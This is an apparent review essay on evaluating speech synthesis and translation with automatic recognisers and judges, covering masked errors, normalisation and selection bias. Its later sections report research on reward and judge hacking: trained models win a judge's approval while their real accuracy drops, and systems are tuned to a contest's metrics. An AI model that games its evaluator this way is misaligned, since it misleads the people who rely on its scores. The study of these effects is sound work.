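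Spelling can also hide a difference between two synthesisers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sarashina2.2-TTS*, compared their own Japanese system with others on 13,095 sentences, each testing one reading of a kanji. They transcribed the speech once with ordinary Whisper and once with a version they retrained to write only kana. Sarashina2.2-TTS and FireRedTTS-2 were practically tied on the ordinary character error rate, at 5.3%. But when they used the kana transcripts and scored only the kanji under test, the error rate was 5.5% for Sarashina2.2-TTS and 16.4% for FireRedTTS-2.

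Masking explains only part of that contrast. The kanji under test make up a small part of each sentence, so even a perfectly accurate sentence-level score would dilute errors in them. Across whole sentences, the kana error rates were much closer, at 3.4% and 4.3%. Sarashina's developers had also used the kana recogniser to filter some of the system's training data, which may have helped it on this measure. Even so, a tester who relied on the ordinary score would have concluded that the two systems read Japanese about equally well.

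### Corrections of human speech

Recognisers also mask mistakes in human speech. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) tested WhisperX, a tool built on Whisper, on 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts. In one, a speaker said "abit" for "about" just before the name Mitt Romney. When a slip changed only part of a word, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81% of the time and the mistake 2% of the time. When the speaker said a different word entirely, it wrote the intended word 43% of the time and the mistake 31% of the time.

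Alderete and colleagues counted both outcomes as accurate, which is reasonable for a podcast transcript. In a test of a synthetic voice, most of those corrections would hide the voice's errors. The percentages are approximate because the program that sorted the transcripts was right about 85% of the time. Many speakers also corrected themselves aloud, which gave WhisperX the intended word. WhisperX corrected errors more often when a speaker broke off halfway through a wrong word. With less sound to use, it probably relied more on its predictions of likely words.

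*Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Dietz Smith, Yee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the role of expectation. It tested Whisper on recordings of children aged 5 to 9 reading aloud, with and without giving the model the text they were supposed to read. Supplying the text to an untuned Whisper model reduced the share of the children's word substitutions that appeared in its transcripts from 89% to 52%. For adults with conditions such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy, the share fell from 92% to 63%.

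Yet the text made the transcripts more accurate overall. The word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser, fell from 9.7% to 7.9% for the children and from 27.4% to 9.9% for the adults, even though Whisper had become worse at finding substituted words. By contrast, *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) found that a prompt full of mistakes helped Whisper to preserve children's mistakes.

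Strong recognisers do not hide all speech errors. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) examined 11,218 recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech. The error rates of Qwen3-ASR and Whisper Large v3 rose with human ratings of severity (correlations of about 0.4). A system tuned to use context recovered only 17% of the words that an audio-only system had missed because of consonant errors, and 20% of those missed because of vowel errors.

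On some material, a matching transcript is very good evidence of correct speech. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on Dutch children reading words and sentences aloud. About half of the recordings contained at least one mistake, but when the researchers accepted only those whose transcript matched the text exactly, at least 98.3% of the accepted recordings were correct. However, children who are learning to read often break words up or spell them out, which leaves more evidence in the audio than when a synthetic voice fluently reads a snooker score as a range.

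## Would a weaker speech recogniser give a fairer test?

If a strong recogniser uses context to correct a synthetic voice's mistakes, one obvious remedy is to test with a recogniser that relies less on context. It would depend mostly on the sound, so flaws in the sound should show up as errors in its transcripts. Ménestrel, Kolossa and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about software that disguises a speaker's voice in *Limitations of WER for Intelligibility Evaluation in Speech Anonymization*. A recogniser that compensates for unclear audio can make the disguised speech seem easier to understand than it is.

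Other researchers have chosen recognisers on this principle. *Building Tailored Speech Recognizers for Japanese Speaking Assessment* (2025) calls CTC the best choice when a recogniser should correct as little as possible, though it notes that even a CTC recogniser can learn which words are likely. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that CTC recognisers will give more literal transcripts of people who stutter. Luo and Wan's audit is also consistent with the principle, since Paraformer hid far fewer errors than Qwen3-ASR.

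But a fair test must also pass good speech, which that comparison could not check. When Michot and colleagues tested recognisers on Swiss schoolchildren, the smallest model they tried, a CTC recogniser called Wav2Vec Base, made 55 errors for every 100 words, compared with 25 for Whisper Large. A recogniser that weak would expose most of a voice's mistakes, but only because it also mistranscribes so much correct speech.

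### What listeners make of cleaned-up speech

De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, ran a listening test to find out which recognisers behave like people. They put English recordings with added background noise through five speech enhancement systems, which are designed to remove noise. The added noise ranged from slightly louder than the speech to a tenth of its power.

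Twenty listeners each transcribed 21 recordings: three clean, three noisy and three from each enhancement system. Seven recognisers transcribed the same material. The scores are word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

QuartzNet and wav2vec2 are CTC recognisers, and the researchers ran them without an external language model. Parakeet is a transducer trained on about 120,000 hours of speech. The Whisper models are encoder-decoders, also trained on very large datasets.

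| Recording | Listeners | QuartzNet | wav2vec2 | Whisper Base (English) | Parakeet | Whisper Large v3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Noisy | 85.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% | 85.9% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| After NCSN++M | 81.2% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| After SE-Mamba | 77.7% | 72.7% | 76.5% | 81.1% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| After StoRM | 76.7% | 66.2% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
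| After SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1% | 62.3% | 74.3% | 77.7% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| After SGMSE+ | 69.0% | 59.7% | 68.5% | 68.7% | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| Rank correlation with listeners | | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five systems made speech easier for QuartzNet to recognise, and SE-Mamba raised its accuracy from 58.2% to 72.7%. Four of the five helped wav2vec2. The listeners, however, did better on the noisy recordings than on any cleaned version, and SE-Mamba lowered their accuracy from 85.6% to 77.7%. Cleaning also lowered the accuracy of Parakeet and all the Whisper models.

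The rank correlations compare each recogniser's ordering of the seven conditions with the listeners' ordering, and 1.00 means the two are identical. With so few conditions the correlations are imprecise, but the 95% intervals for QuartzNet (0.21 to 0.75) and Parakeet (0.86 to 1.00) do not overlap. On individual recordings the advantage over QuartzNet mostly disappears, with rank correlations of 0.74 for QuartzNet, 0.73 for Parakeet and 0.80 for the best Whisper model.

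Almost all of the weak recognisers' disagreement with listeners comes from the noisy recordings. Among the five enhancement systems alone, wav2vec2 gives exactly the listeners' order, with scores within two points of theirs, and QuartzNet only swaps the top two. A tester could have safely used wav2vec2 to choose between enhancement systems, but would have got the wrong answer when deciding whether to use enhancement at all. Its error was about 15 points on noisy speech and close to zero on cleaned speech, and an error that depends on the condition can reverse a comparison.

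The likely reason is the recognisers' training data. Enhancement removes noise but also distorts the speech, and de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the large recognisers were trained on plenty of noisy speech but little with these distortions. Earlier studies they cite found that the distortions do more damage than leftover noise.

Lack of context may therefore have little to do with QuartzNet's result. QuartzNet and wav2vec2 differ from the other recognisers both in how they use context and in how much noisy speech they were trained on, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Size does not explain the pattern, because Whisper Base is smaller than wav2vec2 yet came within four points of the listeners in every condition.

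Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, found the same harm with four modern recognisers on 500 mock medical consultations. They applied one enhancement model to the original recordings and to nine noisy versions of them. The error rate rose in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With loud hospital noise, enhancement raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. The study had no human listeners, so it can't show whether enhancement would also have made the speech harder for people to understand. The researchers build dictation software for doctors, so their goal was the recogniser's accuracy itself.

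### Noise that barely affects a strong recogniser

A strong recogniser can match the listeners' ranking and still understate how much noise affects them. Adding noise to clean speech lowered the listeners' accuracy by 9.5 points, but it lowered Parakeet's by only 2 and Whisper Large v3 Turbo's by 4. An enhancement system that left half the noise in place would lose very little on Parakeet's score. QuartzNet overstates the effect at least as badly, since the same noise lowered its accuracy by 36 points.

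For this reason de Oliveira and colleagues warn that scores from strong recognisers may hide leftover noise. They point to measures of the sound itself, which rank the recordings quite differently. POLQA, a standard program that predicts how people will rate sound quality on a five-point scale, gave the noisy recordings 1.86 and the cleaned ones 2.37 to 2.79. By that standard enhancement did make the recordings sound cleaner, so QuartzNet's result that enhancement helps was correct.

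Enhancement can make speech sound cleaner but harder to understand. SGMSE+ had the best score of the enhancement systems on SCOREQ, another predictor of quality ratings, with 3.46 against 1.91 for the noisy recordings, yet listeners recovered the fewest words from its output. SGMSE+ is a generative model, and such models produce natural-sounding speech but can replace one speech sound with another. Even on ESTOI, a measure designed to predict intelligibility, all five systems' scores were higher than those of the noisy speech, which listeners understood better.

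### Runaway transcripts and text rules

Strong recognisers also have a failure that weak ones mostly lack. On difficult audio, Whisper sometimes writes the same words over and over. In one case word accuracy fell to −2061%, which means more than 21 errors for every word in the script. If one recording in a hundred failed this badly, the system's average would drop by more than 20 points.

de Oliveira and colleagues therefore treated any accuracy below zero as zero. Without that rule, the rank correlation between Whisper Base (English) and the listeners dropped from 1.00 to 0.64, not much better than QuartzNet's. They note that a tester could instead take the median, or use a related measure, the match error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Published scores rarely come with such details, but here the rule mattered about as much as the choice of recogniser.

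Text normalisation can also change the ranking. In a further test on 676 recordings, the researchers left punctuation in the texts. QuartzNet and wav2vec2 do not output punctuation, so their accuracy fell by about 10 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the recordings, leaving punctuation in changed the ranking of enhancement systems in 18.6% of samples for QuartzNet and 16.6% for wav2vec2. Replacing the true script with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording changed the rankings about as often. It also raised accuracy by about 2 points, since a recogniser's transcripts of the same speech tend to match.

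Ménestrel and colleagues point out that without normalisation, writing "color" for "colour" can count as an error although listeners would notice no difference. But normalisation can also remove evidence. Michot and colleagues had to change Whisper's standard normaliser because it expanded contractions such as "it's", which would have separated some of the children's words from the marks that labelled them as mistakes.

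The rules for preparing text before synthesis matter too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that these rules differ between developers, for example in how they handle words with more than one reading. "Forty-two" is easier for a synthesiser to read correctly than "42". The choice of sentences can matter even more. Using the same recogniser and synthesiser (MaskGCT), Yang and colleagues measured a word error rate of 2.63% on a popular selection of 40 sentences from a standard test set and 4.22% on 1,234 sentences from the same set.

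### Measuring the recogniser on human speech

Most testers can't recruit twenty listeners, but they can run the recogniser on human recordings of the test sentences to see how many errors it makes when the speech is presumably fine. *SEAM* (2026), which presents a speech synthesis method for languages with little training data, simply subtracts this baseline from the error rate for synthetic speech. Its recogniser got 4.88% of characters wrong in human Russian speech and 7.68% in synthetic speech, so the paper attributes the difference of 2.80 percentage points to the synthesiser.

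Subtracting a baseline makes scores in different languages easier to compare. Russian is much harder for this recogniser than French, where its error rate on human speech is 0.63%. But subtracting a baseline cannot make a comparison between two synthesisers fairer, because both scores fall by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same.

The subtraction also assumes that the recogniser makes as many errors of its own on synthetic speech as on human speech. Yang and colleagues found a word error rate of 1.47% for the synthesiser MELLE and 1.61% for human recordings, so subtraction would give MELLE a negative error rate. When people transcribed the same speech, the rates were practically equal, at 1.06% and 1.09%. Synthetic speech is often more regular than human speech, which may make it easier for a recogniser.

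Borodin and colleagues instead used human recordings to check individual words. They took 500 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and generated speech for each with two synthesisers, F5-TTS and Kokoro. They used OWSM, an open recogniser similar to Whisper, as the evaluator and checked its results with two other recognisers, Whisper large-v3-turbo and wav2vec2.

OWSM missed 1.5% of common words in the human recordings and 32.9% of very rare words (those that occur less than about once in three million words). Very rare words made up under 4% of the text but about a third of the words it missed. On a second collection, FLEURS, which contains more names and numbers, OWSM missed 66.7% of very rare words, although there were only 60 of them.

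A weaker recogniser would not have solved this problem. Context offers little help in recognising an invented name, but ignoring context does not help much either. Whisper missed 31.8% of the very rare LibriSpeech words, and wav2vec2, the CTC recogniser without a language model, missed 30.3%, even though it was trained on LibriSpeech.

For just over half of the words that OWSM missed, at least one of the other two recognisers transcribed the word correctly from the same recording. In those cases, the speaker probably said the word clearly and OWSM made the error. All three missed 21.6% of the very rare words, so this method cannot measure how well a synthesiser pronounces them.

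### Three ways to count an error

The researchers generated eight versions of each sentence with F5-TTS and counted errors under three rules. Under the ordinary round-trip rule, a word is an error if OWSM fails to write it for any of the eight versions. The second rule looks stricter and excludes every word that OWSM also missed in the human recording. The third rule, adjudication, applies only to words that at least one of the three recognisers wrote correctly from the human recording, and counts a word as an error only if none of them writes it correctly for any synthetic version.

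| Word | Correct from the human recording | Round trip | Dropping missed words | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | All three | Error | Error | Error |
| Tessa | All three | Error | Error | Correct |
| stile | Whisper and wav2vec2 | Error | Dropped | Correct |
| Veolan | Whisper only | Error | Dropped | Error |

In the synthetic speech, all three recognisers wrote something like "fuby" for "Phoebe", which suggests that F5-TTS mispronounced it. OWSM wrote "style" for "stile", but the two words sound the same and the other two recognisers wrote "stile".

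In the ordinary round trip, F5-TTS had an apparent error rate of 0.63% and Kokoro one of 0.72%. Adjudication cut both to 0.22%. Some fall was inevitable, because each word now had three times as many chances of being transcribed correctly. But the fall was just as large when the researchers used only one synthetic version of each sentence, with F5-TTS's rate dropping from 1.51% to 0.63%.

With one version, adjudication also reversed the order of the two synthesisers. Kokoro had a higher error rate than F5-TTS in the ordinary round trip (2.26% against 1.51%) but a lower one after adjudication (0.43% against 0.63%). Borodin and colleagues chose not to compare the two systems, since they varied the voices in different ways, and they give no margin of error for this gap. Still, most of Kokoro's apparent errors disappeared once other recognisers checked them, which someone choosing a synthesiser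 from the round-trip figures alone would not have known.

Very rare words still had the highest error rates after adjudication, at 3.4% for F5-TTS and 4.7% for Kokoro, while common words had almost no errors. These rates are based on only 10 and 14 errors. Across all words, each synthesiser had 23 remaining errors, but many were not mispronunciations. Eight of the errors for F5-TTS and 15 for Kokoro were spelling variants (such as "Bessy" for "Bessie"), words that sound alike or faults in the text.

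### Why dropping the difficult words is unfair

Ignoring words that the recogniser can't transcribe even from human speech removes the ones a synthesiser is most likely to get wrong, because words that are hard for a recogniser tend to be hard for a synthesiser too. On words that OWSM missed in human speech, the other two recognisers found errors by F5-TTS 3.9% of the time and by Kokoro 4.9% of the time. On words that OWSM transcribed correctly from human speech, they found errors 0.2% of the time. Ignoring the missed words therefore helps a synthesiser most if it is bad at unusual names.

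It also leaves many false errors in place. The other recognisers could check 30 of the F5-TTS errors that remained after the dropping, and in 16 of those cases they wrote the word correctly for at least one synthetic version. For Kokoro, they did so in 23 of 36.

Part of the contrast may come from the recognisers used as judges. Whisper and wav2vec2 both correctly transcribed only 30% of the words that OWSM missed in human speech, so some of the errors they found there may be their own. Borodin and colleagues had prepared a listening test to settle such cases but had not run it. The study therefore relies entirely on recognisers, and all three can make the same mistake.

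Adjudication also makes masked errors more likely, because a misread word passes if even one recogniser fills in the correct word from context. In the audit by Luo and Wan, more misreadings got past at least one set-up than got past the default one alone. The rule suits rare names, where the main danger is that the recogniser gets correct speech wrong. It would make the test worse for snooker scores and aircraft models, because the danger there is that the recogniser transcribes misread words as if they had been read correctly.

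### When every word counts the same

Word error rate would be a flawed measure even with a perfect recogniser, because it gives every word equal weight. *SP-MCQA* (Tee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information people took from synthetic speech. Four synthesisers read 550 passages of American radio news, chosen because they were rich in names and numbers, and forty listeners answered multiple-choice questions about the key facts.

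FishSpeech had the lowest word error rate, 5.7%, but its listeners answered only 81.2% of the questions correctly, the worst result of the four. CosyVoice 2 had an error rate of 9.0% and the best comprehension score, 90.4%. Human recordings had an error rate of 8.1%, partly because the researchers' software had cut them up imprecisely, but scored 92.0% on comprehension.

The listeners' comments explain much of the reversal. CosyVoice 2 sometimes added a stray sound like "nine" at the end of a sentence, which raised its error rate but usually left the facts intact. FishSpeech dropped or shortened important words, leaving out "Ala.", the abbreviation for Alabama, and turning 2,000 into 2. Listeners wrongly chose "other", the option for when no listed answer fits, on 11.9% of questions for FishSpeech and 3.5% for CosyVoice 2.

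A weaker recogniser would not fix this, because a missing "Ala." counts as one word error in any accurate transcript, the same as a stray "nine". The passages and questions concentrate on the words that FishSpeech handled badly, so its disadvantage would probably be smaller on ordinary text, though news, addresses and phone menus contain many such words.

Yang and colleagues draw on this result to recommend that testers measure whether key information survives, as well as counting word errors. They consider the word error rate good for identifying severe failures but poor for measuring small differences between good systems. They also note that recogniser-based tests often fail to detect misread mathematical formulas.

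### Understanding or fidelity

Whether a weaker recogniser is fairer depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to predict how much people will understand, the recogniser should fail where people fail, and people use context too. In the enhancement study, the recognisers with the most training on noisy speech came closest to that. If the tester wants to know whether the sound is faithful, meaning how much noise remains or whether the voice said the right syllable, a recogniser that repairs what it receives is a poor choice. A more literal one is better, provided the tester also measures how often it fails on correct speech.

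The voice that misread "Il-76" would do well on the first question, since listeners can still work out which aircraft it means, but badly on the second.

Testers who care about fidelity can remove context from the text instead of weakening the recogniser. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers*, Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026) played single words to about 100 people, who chose between two words that differed in one sound, such as "back" and "bag". The speech came from clean recordings, one synthesiser and four programs that disguise a speaker's voice. The intelligibility score was right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the total, so guessing would give zero.

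The single-word results contradicted those from the usual test on whole sentences. The program with the lowest word error rate on sentences, 4.31%, had the lowest intelligibility on single words, 70.4%. Another had an error rate of 5.90% but the highest single-word intelligibility of the four, 85.2%. Context may have helped the recogniser identify words in the first program's sentences. But that program works by recognising speech and resynthesising it, so it may also have handled whole sentences better than isolated words.

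Twelve recognisers were given the same two-choice test. Without the context, the two CTC models had no clear advantage. Each explained about 17% of the variation in listeners' scores between recordings, compared with 14% for Whisper Large v3 and 24% for Cohere Transcribe, the best of the twelve. All twelve combined explained 40%.

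## What goes wrong when the evaluator also helped to select or train the outputs?

Developers often use the same recogniser or judge both to score finished outputs and to choose which outputs to keep or provide reward in training. The system then adapts to that evaluator, including its mistakes. If the same evaluator or a closely related one later scores the system, the scores will overstate the improvement.

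The simplest case is best-of-N selection. Many speech synthesisers start from random noise, so they read the same sentence slightly differently each time. A developer can generate N readings, transcribe each one with a recogniser, and keep the reading whose transcript is closest to the text. The recogniser is then the selector, which some papers call a verifier.

Suppose a synthesiser produces two readings of a sentence. The first gets every word right, but the selector misspells an unusual surname when transcribing it. The second omits a short word, but the selector fills it in from context. The selector counts one error in the first reading and none in the second, so it keeps the second. A related evaluator will probably fill in the same word and count no errors, while an unrelated one is more likely to detect the omission.

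The same thing happens on average over many sentences. A candidate's score combines its real quality with the selector's mistakes about it, so picking the highest score favours both better candidates and overrated ones. Suppose that quality and mistakes vary equally among candidates, are independent, and follow bell curves. Half of the rise in the selector's scores is then real improvement, and half comes from mistakes in the chosen candidates' favour. An evaluator whose mistakes are unrelated to the selector's would show only the real half, while one whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.6 with the selector's would show 80% of the rise.

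### Selecting synthetic speech

In *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, Yu and Kang (2026) looked for this effect in speech from the synthesiser F5-TTS. F5-TTS produced three readings of each of 1,127 texts from an audiobook collection, and a speech recogniser selected the reading with the lowest combined word and character error rate. The selectors were a wav2vec 2.0 model and two sizes of Distil-Whisper, a compact version of Whisper trained on Whisper's transcripts. Three other recognisers then scored the selected recordings: Whisper large v3, a larger wav2vec 2.0 model, and HuBERT, which belongs to a third family. The table gives the word error rates from these three recognisers.

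| Selector | Whisper evaluator | wav2vec 2.0 evaluator | HuBERT evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.99% | 1.41% | 1.74% |
| Distil-Whisper, small | 2.04% | 1.50% | 1.77% |
| Distil-Whisper, large | 1.88% | 1.45% | 1.74% |
| All three, by average rank | 1.91% | 1.45% | 1.76% |

The large Distil-Whisper model is the best selector when Whisper is the evaluator, and the wav2vec 2.0 selector is the best when wav2vec 2.0 is the evaluator. The two perform equally well when HuBERT is the evaluator. A developer who used only Whisper or only wav2vec 2.0 as the evaluator would therefore choose a selector from that evaluator's family.

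However, the two selectors differ by only 0.11 points under Whisper, or about one word in 900, and 0.04 points under wav2vec 2.0, or one word in 2,500. Yu and Kang tested each selector against unselected speech but not against the other selector, so part of the reversal could be chance. They also report two different p-values for what they describe as the same test of the 1.88% result. The text gives 0.030 and a table gives below 0.001, both of which would count as significant. For the wav2vec 2.0 selector's 1.99%, the two values are 0.31 and 0.05, which would lead to different conclusions.

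Selecting outputs with the small Distil-Whisper model hardly improved their score from the Whisper evaluator, even though the two models come from the same family. Being related to the evaluator evidently doesn't help when the selector is weak.

### How much of the possible gain a selector finds

Yu and Kang also measured the oracle headroom, which is the largest improvement that selection could produce from a given set of candidates. Each evaluator transcribed all three readings of every text, and an imaginary perfect selector, the oracle, kept whichever reading had the fewest errors by that evaluator's count. Under Whisper, the error rate was 2.04% for the first reading and 1.42% for the oracle's choice, a headroom of 0.63 points before rounding. A selector's recovery is the share of the headroom that it captures:

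recovery = (error without selection − error with selection) ÷ (error without selection − oracle's error)

Under the Whisper evaluator, the large Distil-Whisper selector recovered 26.0% of the headroom and the wav2vec 2.0 selector recovered 7.9%. Under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator, the Distil-Whisper selector recovered 18.2% and the wav2vec 2.0 selector 26.1%. Both recovered 27.1% under HuBERT. The selector related to the evaluator therefore recovered more than three times as much as the other under Whisper, but only 1.4 times as much under wav2vec 2.0.

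Part of the headroom comes from the evaluator's mistakes rather than real improvement, because the oracle chooses outputs using the evaluator's own transcripts. A selector unrelated to the evaluator can't recover that part, however well it recognises speech, but a related selector can recover some of it.

Judges can also be bad at picking the best output, even when their scores look respectable overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but choosing the answer it scored highest recovered only 21% of the possible gain. That answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

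Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts led to worse answers from every system. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two answers the same score about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

### Combining selectors from two families

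Yu and Kang next raised the number of candidates to ten and combined the wav2vec 2.0 selector with the large Distil-Whisper one. Each selector ranked the ten readings, and Yu and Kang tried two rules for combining the ranks. The first rule selected the reading with the best average rank. The second compared readings by the worse of their two ranks and selected the one for which this was best. For example, a reading ranked 1st by one selector and 8th by the other has the same average rank, 4.5, as a reading ranked 4th and 5th. Between these two, the second rule selects the reading ranked 4th and 5th, because its worse rank is 5th rather than 8th.

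| Selector, ten candidates | Whisper evaluator | wav2vec 2.0 evaluator | HuBERT evaluator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.98% | 1.40% | 1.72% | 1.70% |
| Distil-Whisper, large | 1.72% | 1.44% | 1.68% | 1.61% |
| Both, average rank | 1.81% | 1.41% | 1.60% | 1.61% |
| Both, worse rank | 1.80% | 1.40% | 1.62% | 1.61% |

Increasing the number of candidates from three to ten lowered the Distil-Whisper selector's error rate by 0.16 points under Whisper, a related model, but by only 0.06 under HuBERT and 0.01 under wav2vec 2.0. This would be expected if more candidates gave the selector more chances to find recordings that suit Whisper's quirks. However, the wav2vec 2.0 selector's error rate barely changed under its own related evaluator.

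Under HuBERT, both combined selectors beat both single selectors, by 0.06 to 0.12 points. On the mean of the three evaluators, they only tied with Distil-Whisper alone, but that comparison is less fair because the mean includes evaluators related to the two single selectors. With five candidates, the average-rank rule was the only set-up that significantly improved on unselected speech under all three evaluators.

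### Why a similar recogniser may not give similar scores

Related recognisers might favour the same recordings because they process sound in similar ways. To check, Yu and Kang compared the recognisers' internal representations of 500 synthetic recordings, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The small Distil-Whisper model and Whisper Medium scored 0.98, while HuBERT and the larger wav2vec 2.0 model scored 0.55. If similar representations explained the bias, the first pair should have agreed more closely about which selection methods worked.

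Across Yu and Kang's 13 selection set-ups, the error rates from the two Whisper-family models had a correlation of −0.52, while those from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had a correlation of 0.94. Yu and Kang conclude that the bias comes from a shared identity or training lineage rather than general similarity. Their evidence against similarity is stronger than their evidence for lineage. They compared only six pairs of evaluators, and leaving out the Whisper pair changes the overall trend from negative to positive. The small Distil-Whisper model also served as a selector, so it may have been scoring some of its own choices.

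The study used one synthesiser and one collection of texts, and no listeners rated the speech. It can therefore show that evaluators disagree about the selectors, but not which selector produced the better speech.

### Selected translations and human raters

Research on machine translation has included that human check. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used an early Gemini model to produce 128 translations of each passage and various automatic metrics to choose among them. On every metric that scores translations against a reference, the translations selected with that metric had the best result. When the neural network MetricX was used for selection, the MetricX error score fell from 1.58 to 0.66. Scores also improved on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, but fell from 26.4 to 18.1 on BLEU, which counts overlapping words.

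Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They generally found the translations chosen by a single metric no better than the model's ordinary output, and in some languages significantly worse, even though other neural metrics rated those translations as better. Switching to a different evaluator is therefore not enough if it has learned to score translations in a similar way. In one example, a seller said that an item had not shipped yet, but MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both favoured a fluent translation that said the item was out of stock.

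Combining many metrics did help, and raters significantly preferred the translations selected with the best combination over the model's ordinary output. Earlier studies had found real gains from selecting with a single metric, but Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from improved fluency, and newer models are already fluent.

### Training against an evaluator

Selection is limited to outputs that a model already produces. Training with an evaluator's scores as the reward changes the model, so it can learn to produce more outputs that the evaluator scores highly.

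A recent translation contest shows how training a system with automatic evaluators can affect its place in a public ranking. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. That ranking usually combined five evaluators, including a smaller XCOMET model and two judges that used a version of the training judge's grading method. Human raters placed the system lower in most languages, between 8th and 12th for English to Japanese. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs.

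The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that some entrants had optimised for the ranking's own metrics and that combining several metrics might not solve the problem. The contest can't show how much of the drop the training caused, because nobody entered a version of the same system trained without those rewards. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good translator, although the automatic ranking overrated it. It was the best of the smaller, openly released systems for 10 language pairs.

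*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on judge hacking, in which a model learns to get higher ratings from a judge without getting better at the task. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. A judge rated their solutions without access to the correct answers, and training reinforced the solutions with higher ratings. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and judge, using eight different judges.

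The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers before training and 91% after, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Comparing the model before and after training with that judge would have shown a gain of 34 percentage points instead of a loss of 8.

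Wang also repeated the training with a reward for correct final answers. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was specific to the judges' rewards. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges' rewards may not explain why it failed to improve. They do appear to have caused its decline, because its accuracy fell to 9% and 2% under the two smallest judges it trained with but stayed at 32% when the reward was for correct answers.

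### The judge's ability or its lead over the model

The risk of judge hacking may depend on how far the judge is ahead of the model being trained, or on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To compare these theories, Wang measured the depth of hacking, which is how far the judge's false acceptance rate had risen from its starting level towards 100%.

The depth of hacking correlated more strongly with how well the judge had separated right from wrong answers before training (−0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) than with the gap between judge and model (−0.30, with an interval that included zero). The speed of hacking is also evidence against the theory that a wide gap protects the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter model was further behind its 3-billion judge than the 1.5-billion model was behind its 7-billion judge, but it fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner.

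Within each family, larger judges were harder to fool. Training the smaller model raised the false acceptance rate from 45% to 99% for a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 16% to 47% for one with 7 billion. Size predicted this less well across families, since the depth for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% for Qwen to 85% for OLMo.

Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two theories formally. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they graded, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model is clearly more capable than its judge. The judges also answered yes or no without reasoning first, and all the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

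Even the best judge's false acceptance rate roughly tripled after training, so error rates measured on the old model no longer apply to the new one. Relying on a judge that was checked only before training can therefore reverse the result of a comparison between the two models, because the judge's error rate differs between them.

### Preference leakage

A system can pick up a judge's preferences from its training data, even if the developer never used that judge as a reward. Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preference Leakage* that when the judge is related to the stronger model, the student learns habits of style and format that the judge favors, and the judge scores the student too highly. They call this preference leakage.

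To measure preference leakage, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models (the teachers) judged the trained copies (the students) against each other. For a pair of students with different teachers, the researchers calculated the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers. The preference leakage score is the average of these two percentages. If the students are evenly matched and each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student's average win rate is 50%, and the score is 20% because 60 is 20% more than 50.

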